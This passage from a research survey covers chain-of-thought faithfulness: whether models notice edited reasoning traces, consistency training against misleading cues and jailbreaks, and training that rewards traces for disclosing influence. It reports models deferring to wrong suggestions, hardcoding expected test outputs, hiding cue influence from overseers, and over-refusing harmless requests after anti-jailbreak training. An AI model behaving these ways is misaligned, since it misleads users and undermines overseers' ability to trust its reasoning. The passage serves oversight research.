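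Jia and Mu had much less success in changing outcomes this way, as described earlier. However, they worked with Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model, and derived their directions from probes. In the newer experiment, the vector evidently affects whether a model acts on an error. The gains were small on ordinary problems, and Qwen3-4B sometimes began finding fault with correct solutions. The experiment scored final answers, so it doesn't show whether a model with more of this activity would report the errors it fixes or just fix more of them silently.

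### Whether models can tell that someone edited their trace

A model might also notice that a line is not its own. That would matter for every experiment with injected errors, because a model that recognised the edit could guess that it was in a test and change its behaviour. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, put the question to four open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. Across their experiments, they used six edits:

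- inserting an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest;
- removing one step;
- deleting the second half of the trace;
- paraphrasing one step;
- paraphrasing the whole text they were about to give the model;
- replacing the trace with another model's trace for the same problem.

In the detection tests, the researchers edited a random half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a warning, the models did no better than that. When told that someone had access to their traces and might have changed them, the models scored only modestly above 50%, and often not by a statistically significant amount, even when half of a trace was missing. They were no better at spotting edits while still working on the problem.

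The inserted sentence was generally the easiest edit to detect, but it was very obvious. When the researchers replaced it with a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy fell well below the 50% that a model would score by always answering "unmodified". One possible reason for a score below 50% is that the scoring software, which looked for a verdict in a fixed format, marked responses without one as wrong.

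Models were also about as good at detecting edits to other models' traces as to their own. On MMLU-Pro, no model showed a statistically significant difference. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models recognised strange reasoning in general and had no special knowledge of their own writing. The successful detections fit this conclusion. For example, Qwen noticed that the labels of the answer options were shuffled in a replacement trace, which anyone could have found by comparing the trace with the question.

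In a separate test, the researchers told the models that a trace had been edited and how, and asked them to find the edit. On MMLU-Pro, the models found the irrelevant sentence between 42.5% (gpt-oss-120b) and 89.5% (Qwen) of the time. Every model found a removed or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. In one of the few successes, Kimi noticed that a trace had discussed options A to G and then jumped to I.

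These results are less worrying for oversight than they may sound, because a model can overlook paraphrases and missing steps and still be good at catching errors like 4 × 3 = 14. A paraphrase preserves the meaning, and a missing step need not make the rest wrong. The results are also reassuring about the experiments, since models that rarely recognise an edit are unlikely to be changing their behaviour for the experimenter's benefit. However, they suggest that a model will usually treat an inserted line as its own work, which gives anyone who can write into the trace a good deal of influence.

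Napa and colleagues expect closed frontier models to be the most accurate, but could not test them because their providers don't let outsiders write into the reasoning trace. Han and colleagues faced the same restriction, so they presented the flawed argument as an earlier message from the model and asked it to continue. On maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% for faithfulness and GPT-5.1 scored 13%, largely because GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as the user's and criticised it. That reaction is sensible, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 would catch the same mistake in its own reasoning. For now, only the companies that run these models can test that directly.

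## Training models to ignore misleading cues

Developers can try to train a model not to change its answers in response to cues such as "I believe the answer is B". The most direct way is consistency training, which teaches the model to answer a prompt with a cue the same way it answers that prompt without one. If a model answers 8 to the question about Ana's pens, training pushes it to answer 8 again when the user adds "I think she gets $7 back". Developers don't have to supply the right answer, because the target is the model's own answer to the prompt without the cue.

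### Four things to keep the same

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the original method, known as BCT, which matches the text that the model writes. Let x be a question and x′ the same question with a cue. The original model writes a response y to x, including its reasoning. Training then makes the model more likely to write y in reply to x′, by minimising

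> L(BCT) = −log p(y | x′)

where p(y | x′) is the probability that the model now gives to that response. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answers at random, so that the reasoning would be unrelated to the cue and the model would not simply learn to contradict it.

Before training, suggesting a wrong answer to GPT-3.5 made it choose that answer 23 percentage points more often. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) reduced this effect to 3 points. For eight kinds of cue that the training did not include, BCT reduced the average effect from 43 points to 27. Training the model only on its own answers to prompts without cues reduced it to 38.

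Activation consistency training (ACT) instead matches the activity inside the network as it reads the prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind paper, define its loss as

> L(ACT) = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

where h is the activity in the model during training and h₀ the activity in the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the text after the cue, which is identical in both prompts. The idea grew out of a test on Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers copied the activity from the prompt without a cue into the prompt with one, the share of answers that resisted the cue rose from 49% to 86%. ACT trains the model to produce that activity without the copying.

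*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) introduces AttCT, which trains a model to keep its attention patterns the same when a misleading cue is added. A transformer contains many attention heads, and each uses weights to set how much information it takes from each earlier piece of text. AttCT penalises the difference between a head's weights with and without the cue, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of weights are identical.

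The fourth method, RMCT, matches only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* because of a side effect of BCT. BCT trains the model on responses written without a cue, which never mention one, so it also discourages the model from mentioning cues. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b, responses where a cue had changed the answer mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, which makes the remaining influence harder for an overseer to spot.

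RMCT uses reinforcement learning. Let p′ be the share of sampled responses that give the suggested answer when the cue is present, and p the share when it is absent. Each response to the prompt with the cue earns

> reward = −(p′ − p)(t − p′)

where t is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. If p′ is 40% and p is 5%, a response that follows the cue earns −0.21 and any other earns +0.14. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero.

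The reward doesn't depend on whether the response mentions the cue. Training did not significantly reduce how often models mentioned any kind of cue outside the training data, though gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less often. RMCT worked with 64 questions but had to sample 256 responses to each, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000 questions.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues tried BCT and ACT on Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off. They trained separate models to resist users' suggestions and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, to get around a model's refusal. For comparison, they used DPO, which trains a model towards the response it gives without the cue and away from the response it gives with the cue.

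| Training | Resists a wrong suggestion | Accuracy without suggestions | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 63.8% |

The model already resisted most wrong suggestions, which left little room for improvement. ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error. BCT nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless test requests that were phrased like jailbreaks.

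The training data help explain those refusals. The researchers kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly and answered when disguised, so every jailbreak example trained it to refuse. They expect that adding harmless requests would fix this. Similarly, both the training and the test used only suggestions of wrong answers, so a model that had learned to dismiss every suggestion would have got a perfect score for resistance.

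### What happens to cues that are right

Gupta and colleagues tested this by training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each question came after a suggested answer, which was right in 239 cases. The models answered with a letter and no reasoning. The researchers wrote down their main predictions before running the experiments, and 14 of the 27 they scored were correct.

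All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Before training, Gemma followed 49% of wrong suggestions on questions it could answer without a cue. This fell to 9% after RMCT, 12% after BCT, 24% after ACT and 26% after AttCT. Llama's rate fell from 56% to 4% after RMCT and 35% after BCT, with the other two methods in between. The methods had less effect on five other kinds of cue, and BCT had no effect on Llama's average across them.

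To compare right and wrong cues fairly, the researchers used questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. They then suggested either the right answer or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training.

| Method | Gemma, right cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, right cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
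| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Cues toward the right answer lost about as much influence as cues toward a wrong one. That can only lower accuracy on these questions, because a model that resists a wrong cue still gives its own wrong answer.

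A second comparison counted wrong cues only on questions that the model would otherwise get right, where the cues could do harm. Averaged over several positions of the cue, the loss of helpful influence was 1.1 to 1.4 times the loss of harmful influence. For BCT on Llama, the ratio was 3.6 because BCT barely reduced the harmful influence. Gupta and colleagues would have called a method selective if the ratio were at most 0.5.

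These small models from 2024 could not reason before answering, and a model that reasons might check a suggestion before rejecting it. But Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which Tang and Khanna trained two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, using a target equivalent to BCT's. After training, those models also agreed less often with users who suggested the right answer.

### Cues after the answer options

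The improvement also depended on where the cue appeared. The four methods removed 72–97% of the harmful cue-following when the cue came before the question, as in training. When the cue came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth in either model. BCT removed 18% in Gemma but made Llama follow wrong cues about a fifth more often than before. RMCT remained the most effective, still removing about 60% in Llama. Gemma's tendency to answer D makes RMCT's result for that model look better than it is.

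ACT was less effective against cues at the end, and their greater initial strength doesn't explain why. The original Gemma followed 88% of wrong cues at the end, compared with 49% of those before the question. But among cues that the original Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the harmful influence when they came before the answer options and 17% when they came after.

A test that puts the cue in the same place as in training can make a method look much better than it is. Gautam and colleagues report that AttCT reduced the effect of cues to about 2% of its original size in held-out tests, averaged over five models. When Gupta and colleagues trained Llama with Gautam and colleagues' data and settings, AttCT removed 95% of harmful cue-following when the cue was at the start but only 8% when it was at the end.

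Varying the cue's position during training, as Chua and colleagues had done, made BCT work for cues at the end of the prompt in both models. In Llama, however, it halved the benefit for cues at the start, and cues that pointed to the right answer still lost their influence.

### The attention heads that carry cues

Consistency training could have removed the mechanism through which a cue reaches the answer, or only weakened its effect. Gupta and colleagues had previously identified a few attention heads that carry cues. Some read the suggested letter, and others pass its influence on to the answer. Whenever a trained model still followed a wrong cue, the researchers replaced these heads' activity with their activity on the same prompt without the cue.

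This replacement corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, compared with 82% in the original Gemma and 65% in the original Llama. Replacing random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Most of the remaining errors involved kinds of cue outside the training data, where the old mechanism would be expected to survive. But the replacement also corrected 72–97% of errors on the trained cue alone.

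The researchers then copied groups of layers from the trained models into the original ones to see which part of the network resisted the cues. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two groups before the cue-carrying heads reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement. Copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. These methods seem to reduce how much of the cue reaches the heads, without stopping the heads from passing on the rest.

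If the mechanism is still there, later training might bring back the old behaviour. After a short round of ordinary training on harmless instructions, cue-following rose in every model trained to ignore cues, but it also rose in the original models, so this is only weak evidence of a relapse.

### Why the objective favours ignoring cues

Training also makes models use correct cues less, because a model that ignores cues completely satisfies all four training objectives. ACT's loss is zero if the network processes the text after the cue exactly as it would without the cue, and AttCT's is zero if the attention patterns are identical. RMCT stops changing the model once the two rates are equal. BCT's target is a sample of what the original model writes without the cue, so its average loss is lowest when the model gives every response the same probability with the cue as the original did without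 it.

Training a model to give the same answer with and without a cue discourages it from using right cues as well as wrong ones. To benefit from a right cue, the model must sometimes replace its own wrong answer with the suggested one. The loss penalises this change just as it penalises following a wrong cue, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. For a similar reason, robust image classifiers missed edits that mattered.

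BCT can even teach a model to reject the right answer. When the user's suggested answer was right in the training data, the target was the model's own wrong answer in 144 of 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

### Making existing faults more consistent

If a model's answers without a cue are bad, consistency training can spread them. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave, then tested seven consistency methods on them, including BCT and ACT. The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points.

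| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | +10.0 | +18.8 |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | −17.5 | −17.2 |

The results varied a lot between runs. Agreement with wrong answers rose in 90% of runs with ACT and 65% with BCT, but this difference could be due to chance.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens unstable ones. When the models agreed with the user, they followed a set pattern of validation and praise, while their exploits varied widely. Africa and Mani reconcile their results with those of Irpan and colleagues by noting that the deliberately flawed models often showed the fault even without a cue, so the training copied it. This explanation is plausible for a general habit of praise, but it fits their maths example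 less well, because the version without a cue asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and offers no opinion to agree with.

The risk may be smaller for finished chatbots. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training increased agreement with wrong answers by 19.8 points in the base versions, which had only learned to predict text. The average change was close to zero in the versions trained to follow instructions.

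### Targets that depend on the cue

An obvious remedy is to let the target depend on the cue. Gupta and colleagues tried this in a variant called Bayes-BCT, which treats the speaker as right with probability r. With K answer options, it multiplies the odds of the suggested answer against any other option by

> r(K − 1) / (1 − r)

and then samples the target from the new probabilities. If there are four options and r is 0.8, the factor is 12. A model that gave A 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each would move to 84% for B after someone suggested it. If the model had been 99% sure of A and had spread the rest evenly, B would reach only about 4%.

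The other variant, gold-gated BCT, used the answer key. The researchers kept the model's answer as the target when it was right, replaced it when it was wrong and the cue was right, and dropped the remaining questions.

Neither variant selectively reduced harmful influence. In Gemma, training with r = 0.8 reduced helpful influence 1.45 times as much as harmful influence, compared with 1.26 times for plain BCT and 1.06 times for gold-gated BCT. Both variants preserved more of the effect of right cues than plain BCT did, but also more of the effect of wrong cues. In Llama, neither variant clearly reduced harmful cue-following, averaged over positions.

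Bayes-BCT was unlikely to succeed in this setting. It assumed that the speaker was right 80% of the time, but only 20% of the suggestions in the training data were right. With four options, a speaker who guesses at random is right 25% of the time, and for r = 0.25 the formula gives a factor of 1, which makes Bayes-BCT the same as plain BCT. A model that knew the speaker was this unreliable would have no reason to follow the cue.

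The failure of gold-gated BCT is more informative, because its targets were always right, so the training would have encouraged a model to recognise right answers if it could. Gemma may have learned to do this a little. In the same-question comparison, it followed 61% of right cues and 58% of wrong ones before this training, and 21% and 11% afterwards. Small models that answer immediately may be unable to check most suggestions.

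Another approach is to reward right answers directly. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which cues point to right and wrong answers equally often, so a model can't earn more reward by always following or always opposing them. The small model Qwen3-4B became more accurate when cues were misleading and kept its performance when they were right.

### Learning to accept good persuasion

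A user who disagrees with a model often gives reasons, which the model can assess. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on such disagreements. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by the number of right answers in it and in all the replies that followed from it, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Half of the training examples rewarded keeping a right answer, and half rewarded giving up a wrong one.

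The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B ended up with the right answer in new debates of the same kind.

| Training | Started right, other speaker wrong | Started wrong, other speaker right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training the model only to resist nearly eliminated its ability to accept a correction. It did not improve resistance in this test either, though the three runs differed widely and the model refused to answer questions in some of them. In Mistral-7B, the same training raised resistance from 25% to 65% but lowered acceptance from 66% to 22%.

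Training on both also helped when the user gave no reasons. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the original 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%. After balanced training, it stayed at 73%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made an 8-billion-parameter model change its answer once it had received balanced training. They could predict its choice 96% of the time using only the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model apparently responded to disagreement by comparing the two answers, and it could often recognise a right answer that it had failed to produce.

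Unlike consistency training, this method requires someone to know the right answers to the training questions. The debates contained arguments, so the results don't prove that the same training would make a model selective about suggestions that come without arguments.

### When an opinion counts as evidence

One objection to Gupta and colleagues' standard for selectivity is that "I believe the answer is B" gives no reasons, so a model that ignores it has arguably done nothing wrong, even if B is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of mind by the support available beforehand, not by the outcome. By that standard, two suggestions with the same wording and speaker deserve the same trust whether or not they are right, so an equal loss of influence for right and wrong suggestions would be a sign of success.

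The objection is convincing for suggestions chosen at random or mostly wrong, as in these training sets. It is less convincing for ordinary conversations, where people who volunteer an answer are probably right more often than chance. If a speaker is right 60% of the time on questions with four options, the formula for Bayes-BCT multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 4.5. That should change the answer of a model that was unsure, but not of one that was nearly certain. The speaker's expertise should also affect the weight given to a suggestion. A Stanford professor's view on the temple-mound builders deserves some weight if the professor studies them, and very little if the professor is a chemist.

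A suggestion can also help a model that doesn't trust the speaker at all. Someone who proposes 7 as a factor of 91 has given no evidence, but dividing 91 by 7 is easier than searching for a factor. A model that checks suggestions will accept more right ones than wrong ones. Comparing how a model responds to right and wrong cues is therefore still a useful test of whether it checks them, even if it is a poor test of whether the model trusts people appropriately.

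Recent models respond to how reliable a source seems. Shapira and colleagues told GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models what percentage of earlier questions a source had answered correctly. The models adopted the source's wrong answers more often as the percentage rose. They also followed credible outside sources more often than they followed the user. They behaved much the same whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer, which suggests that they were not just trying to please the user.

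Models that resist users' suggestions also tend to resist suggestions from better sources. In a test where half of the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the source was described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. Some of Opus 5's resistance may be justified if it knows more than the source. But instructions that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less likely to follow trustworthy sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff between resisting unsupported pressure and responding to real evidence, and traces it partly to neurons and attention heads involved in both behaviours.

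Training data could reward models for distinguishing misleading suggestions from useful ones. If each suggestion came with an accurate record of how often the speaker had been right, and the speakers' records differed, a model would answer most accurately by weighing each suggestion by that record. Ignoring every suggestion or following every one would make it less accurate.

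## Training models to follow, correct or explain their reasoning

In consistency training, the target is the answer the model gives without the cue. When the error is in the model's own reasoning trace, developers first have to choose a target. If Ana's trace contains "4 × 3 = 14", they can reward the model for following the error to 6, for recovering the correct answer of 8, or for explaining to a reader in the trace what happened. Researchers have tried all three.

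### Rewarding a model for following its trace

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, start from the idea that a model that relies on its reasoning should change its answer when the reasoning breaks. In their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a trace T for a question X and assigns a probability to each possible answer Y.
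2. A small second network edits the trace, for example by replacing a minus with a plus.
3. A checking program confirms that the original trace was valid and that the edited trace, T′, is not.
4. The model assigns new probabilities to the answers straight after the edited trace.

Training then minimises

> L = −log p(Y = right answer | T, X) − λ · D( p(Y | T, X) ‖ p(Y | T′, X) )

The first term rewards correct answers given after the unedited trace. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiments.

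Because of the minus sign before λ, the model lowers its loss by changing its answer. Suppose that before the edit it gives the right answer a probability of 99% and one wrong answer 1%. If it corrects the error and keeps these probabilities, D is 0. If it swaps them, D is about 4.5 and the loss falls by about 2.25. The objective therefore penalises a model for correcting the error. The new answer doesn't have to follow from the edited trace, since any other answer would also lower the loss.

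On GSM8K, edits to the reasoning trace changed 22.4% of right answers with ordinary fine-tuning and 85.1% with CSR. Accuracy on unedited traces was nearly the same, at 81.3% and 80.5%. But this sensitivity score covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, and each problem has one right answer, so every change it counts is from a right answer to a wrong one. After an edit, the ordinary model still had the right answer on about 63% of all questions and the CSR model on about 12%, not counting any wrong answers that the edit happened to fix.

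In the paper's example, Jessie has $20 and buys four packs of crayons at $2 each. The researchers changed "20 − 8 = 12" in the trace to "20 + 8 = 12". The ordinary model still answered 12, while the CSR model answered 28, and Akter and colleagues take the 28 as proof that the CSR model depends on its trace. But 12 is both the right answer and the result written in the edited line. A model could reach it by copying that result, or by using the fact that Jessie can't have more money after a purchase. To get 28, a model has to accept the false plus sign and redo the sum.

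The checking program makes this worse because it restricts the penalty to edits that software can recognise as errors, and a capable model could often catch these too. CSR therefore trains models to depend mainly on steps they can check, where dependence is hardest to defend.

The method did not make models unstable in general. Their answers stayed the same after rewording 16 to 20 percentage points more often than before. Akter and colleagues also tried an objective that rewarded uncertainty after an edit. Uncertainty seems a more sensible reaction to a broken trace than confidently answering 28, but this objective reduced accuracy more. Two comparison methods, which reward correct steps and do not penalise a model for keeping its answer, raised the sensitivity score to 45.7% and 52.3%. Some dependence on the trace can apparently come from better reasoning alone.

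*LIFT* builds a similar preference into its training data. The researchers replace one step with an irrelevant fact, reworded to match the original's style, and let the model continue. They score the step by how much the original answer's log-probability drops, then train the model on its continuations, giving more weight to those with higher scores. They drop continuations that score below 0.5 because these typically ignore or correct the changed step, and those that score above 8 because these are usually incoherent.

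Training with LIFT raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on GSM8K from 0.58 to 1.33, meaning that a changed step made the original answer about 3.8 times less likely, compared with 1.8 times before. In one example, the smaller Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, an energetic kind of dance music, at a funeral. The question states that funerals are somber and rarely involve dancing. Before training, replacing a step in the model's trace had no effect on its answer. Afterwards, this made the right answer about 20 times less likely, although the question still contained those facts.

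LIFT also needs the right answers to preserve accuracy. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 3.14 for dependence without them, but solved only 39% of the problems in ordinary use. With them, it scored 1.33 and solved 87%. The researchers report no significant loss of accuracy in any model, but Mistral-7B solved 41% of GSM8K problems after LIFT and 50% after training for accuracy alone, and the reported error margins don't overlap.

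The way LIFT supplies these answers also works against its purpose. It appends the right answer to the higher-scoring traces, which are the ones that the changed step has moved furthest from correct reasoning. In Ana's case, a training text would read "4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 6, Answer: 8". A model trained on such texts learns to give answers that contradict its reasoning.

### Rewarding a model for recovering

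The opposite approach starts the model from a bad trace and rewards it only if it still reaches the right answer. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, did this with Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems. In the flawed examples, the model's solution began with a step containing exactly one error. One such step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees. The fraction is upside down, so the formula gives an impossible 252 degrees for the seven-sided polygon in the problem. The model earned 1 for a right final answer and −1 for anything else.

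The table shows how many problems out of 100 each version solved. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| RL without flawed steps | 41 | 19 |
| RL with calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| RL with reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| RL with both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

Chance could easily account for the difference between 24 and 19 problems solved, which the abstract calls a substantial improvement. The standard error of the difference is almost six problems, and Amjith and colleagues concede in their discussion that the error bars overlap. A true gap of this size would reach two standard errors only with about 540 problems. Their suggestion that ordinary RL makes models more vulnerable to errors rests on a difference of one problem, 19 solved instead of 20.

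*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, although it set out to solve a different problem. RL usually compares several attempts at the same question and learns from the differences in reward. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, 16 attempts will all be right in 44% of cases, and the model learns nothing from them. The researchers therefore looked for the rare failures. They sampled 128 attempts at each question from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and selected 2,147 questions that it had solved between 121 and 127 times. They took one failed attempt at each, cut it off at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there.

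Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary RL on the same questions reached 40.7%, and RL on an equal number of new, harder questions reached 44.0%. A version that used less compute, cutting every failed attempt at its midpoint, reached 44.3%.

The researchers then tested recovery on 131 questions by giving each model the first 30% of one of its own attempts. The table gives the accuracy of the continuations.

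| Model | No attempt given | Start of a wrong attempt | Start of a right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on failed attempts | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The trained model recovered better from bad starts but made less use of good ones, as the earlier calculation about weighing evidence would predict. Every trace in the training data came from a failed attempt, so the model learned to rely less on its written reasoning than it should in ordinary use. On these figures, the trained model does better overall if more than about 36% of the unfinished attempts would lead to a wrong answer. On easy questions, where most attempts succeed, the original model would do better.

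Part of the improvement may come from the trained model making its mistakes later, after the 30% mark, rather than recovering from them better. Each model continued its own attempts, so the trained model may have had less to recover from. The study also tested only one small model, and only on maths.

Supervised training on errors has been less successful. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned multiplication and sudoku from worked solutions. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four artificial errors, modelled on mistakes that such models tend to make. This did not teach the models to correct themselves. A model's own failed attempts may be better training material than imitated mistakes, or RL may matter more than the choice of errors.

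Both RL studies reward a model only for its final answer, so it gets the same reward whether it states a correction or makes it silently. A model could therefore get better at recovering from errors while its reasoning traces become less useful to an overseer.

### Rewarding traces that inform a reader

Training can also reward a trace for helping someone predict the model's behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this with cues. They ask the model a question with and without a cue. A second language model, the simulator, reads the cued question and the model's trace and answer, then predicts the model's answer without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the original model rewrites the trace to state the cue's influence, with up to ten tries to produce one from which the simulator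 predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful traces more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

In one example, a user asked whether it is wrong to eat your husband's last doughnut when he was saving it, and suggested that it isn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its trace, called the act minor and agreed, but did not say that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it still agreed with the user, but first wrote that eating the doughnut is typically judged unacceptable, and then, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The reward encourages a model to disclose that it followed a cue, but does not encourage it to resist the cue.

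The abstract reports a gain of 35 points in monitor accuracy, but the measure is not ordinary accuracy. It is

> G-mean = √(share of cue-driven answers that the monitor catches × share of other answers that it clears)

The distinction matters because cues often have no effect. The cues used in training changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to MMLU exam questions 35% of the time. A monitor that never reported influence would be right in the other 65% of cases, yet its G-mean would be zero. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the monitor caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model could also raise the share caught by claiming to follow every cue.

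The improvement carried over to kinds of cue outside the training data, but not to cues that argue against an answer, such as a code comment that marks one option as incorrect. In Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts suspect that language models handle negation badly. Every question had only two options, so an argument against one was in effect an argument for the other, and the model had the same reason to mention both kinds of cue.

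The training lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Hase and Potts think adding a reward for correct answers could prevent this, but they did not test it. They also did not inject errors into traces, and the reward they used would need some changes to work with injected errors. Suppose the simulator had to predict what the model would have answered without the line "4 × 3 = 14". If the model answers 8, the simulator will predict 8 whether or not the trace mentions the error, so correcting the error without mentioning it would again receive the same reward as correcting it openly.

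Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want information to pass from the prompt P through the trace C to the answer A, without a shortcut from P to A. This gives three conditions:

- The trace is sufficient if someone who reads it is left with little uncertainty about the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C) is low.
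- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once one has read the trace, so that the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer.

Necessity resembles strict dependence in ruling out silent corrections, but a correction that the model states can satisfy it. If the model writes "4 × 3 is 12, not 14" before it answers, the information from the question passes through the trace, and the answer depends on the new line. This requires C to include what the model writes after the injected error. Under CSR, the model can't state a correction first because it has to answer immediately after the edit.

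Jia and colleagues tried four changes to the learning step. One blocks the direct connection from the answer back to the prompt during the update, and another keeps the update from strengthening that connection. A third disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt. The fourth, which they call CoT Gradient, lets only the text of the trace shape the update, and it gave the most consistent results.

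The researchers first trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems with a hint from a "Stanford professor" that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to follow the hint without mentioning it. All four methods made the hint appear in the trace more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong. However, the researchers counted any trace that contained the hinted number as a mention, so a trace would count even if the model worked backwards from that number and presented it as its own answer.

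Greater openness did not prevent cheating in a second task. The model had to repair faulty computer code, and its reward depended on a set of visible tests. It could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, which passes those tests but fails on new inputs. Every version of the training led to cheating. With three of the four methods, the traces revealed the cheating much more often than after ordinary RL, so an overseer could have caught it.

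The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary maths problems without hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary RL. But its traces revealed the hint less and less as ordinary RL went on, while such disclosures remained common with CoT Gradient. Accuracy without hints was the same for both methods.

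### When rewards for clarity and correctness collide

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a faithful reasoning trace as one that leads other models to the same conclusion. The model being trained, called the speaker, writes a trace, and the researchers cut it off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three other models, called listeners, continue from each point. The speaker earns a reward for each listener that reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

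The table gives Qwen3-14B's averages over four sets of reasoning problems. The last column measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much accuracy the model loses when someone adds mistakes to its trace.

| Reward | Accuracy | Changed answers that credit the hint | Sensitivity to added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.70 |
| Listener agreement | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.74 |
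| Right answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.68 |
| Sum of the two | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.70 |
| Agreement by RL, then fine-tuning on right answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.73 |

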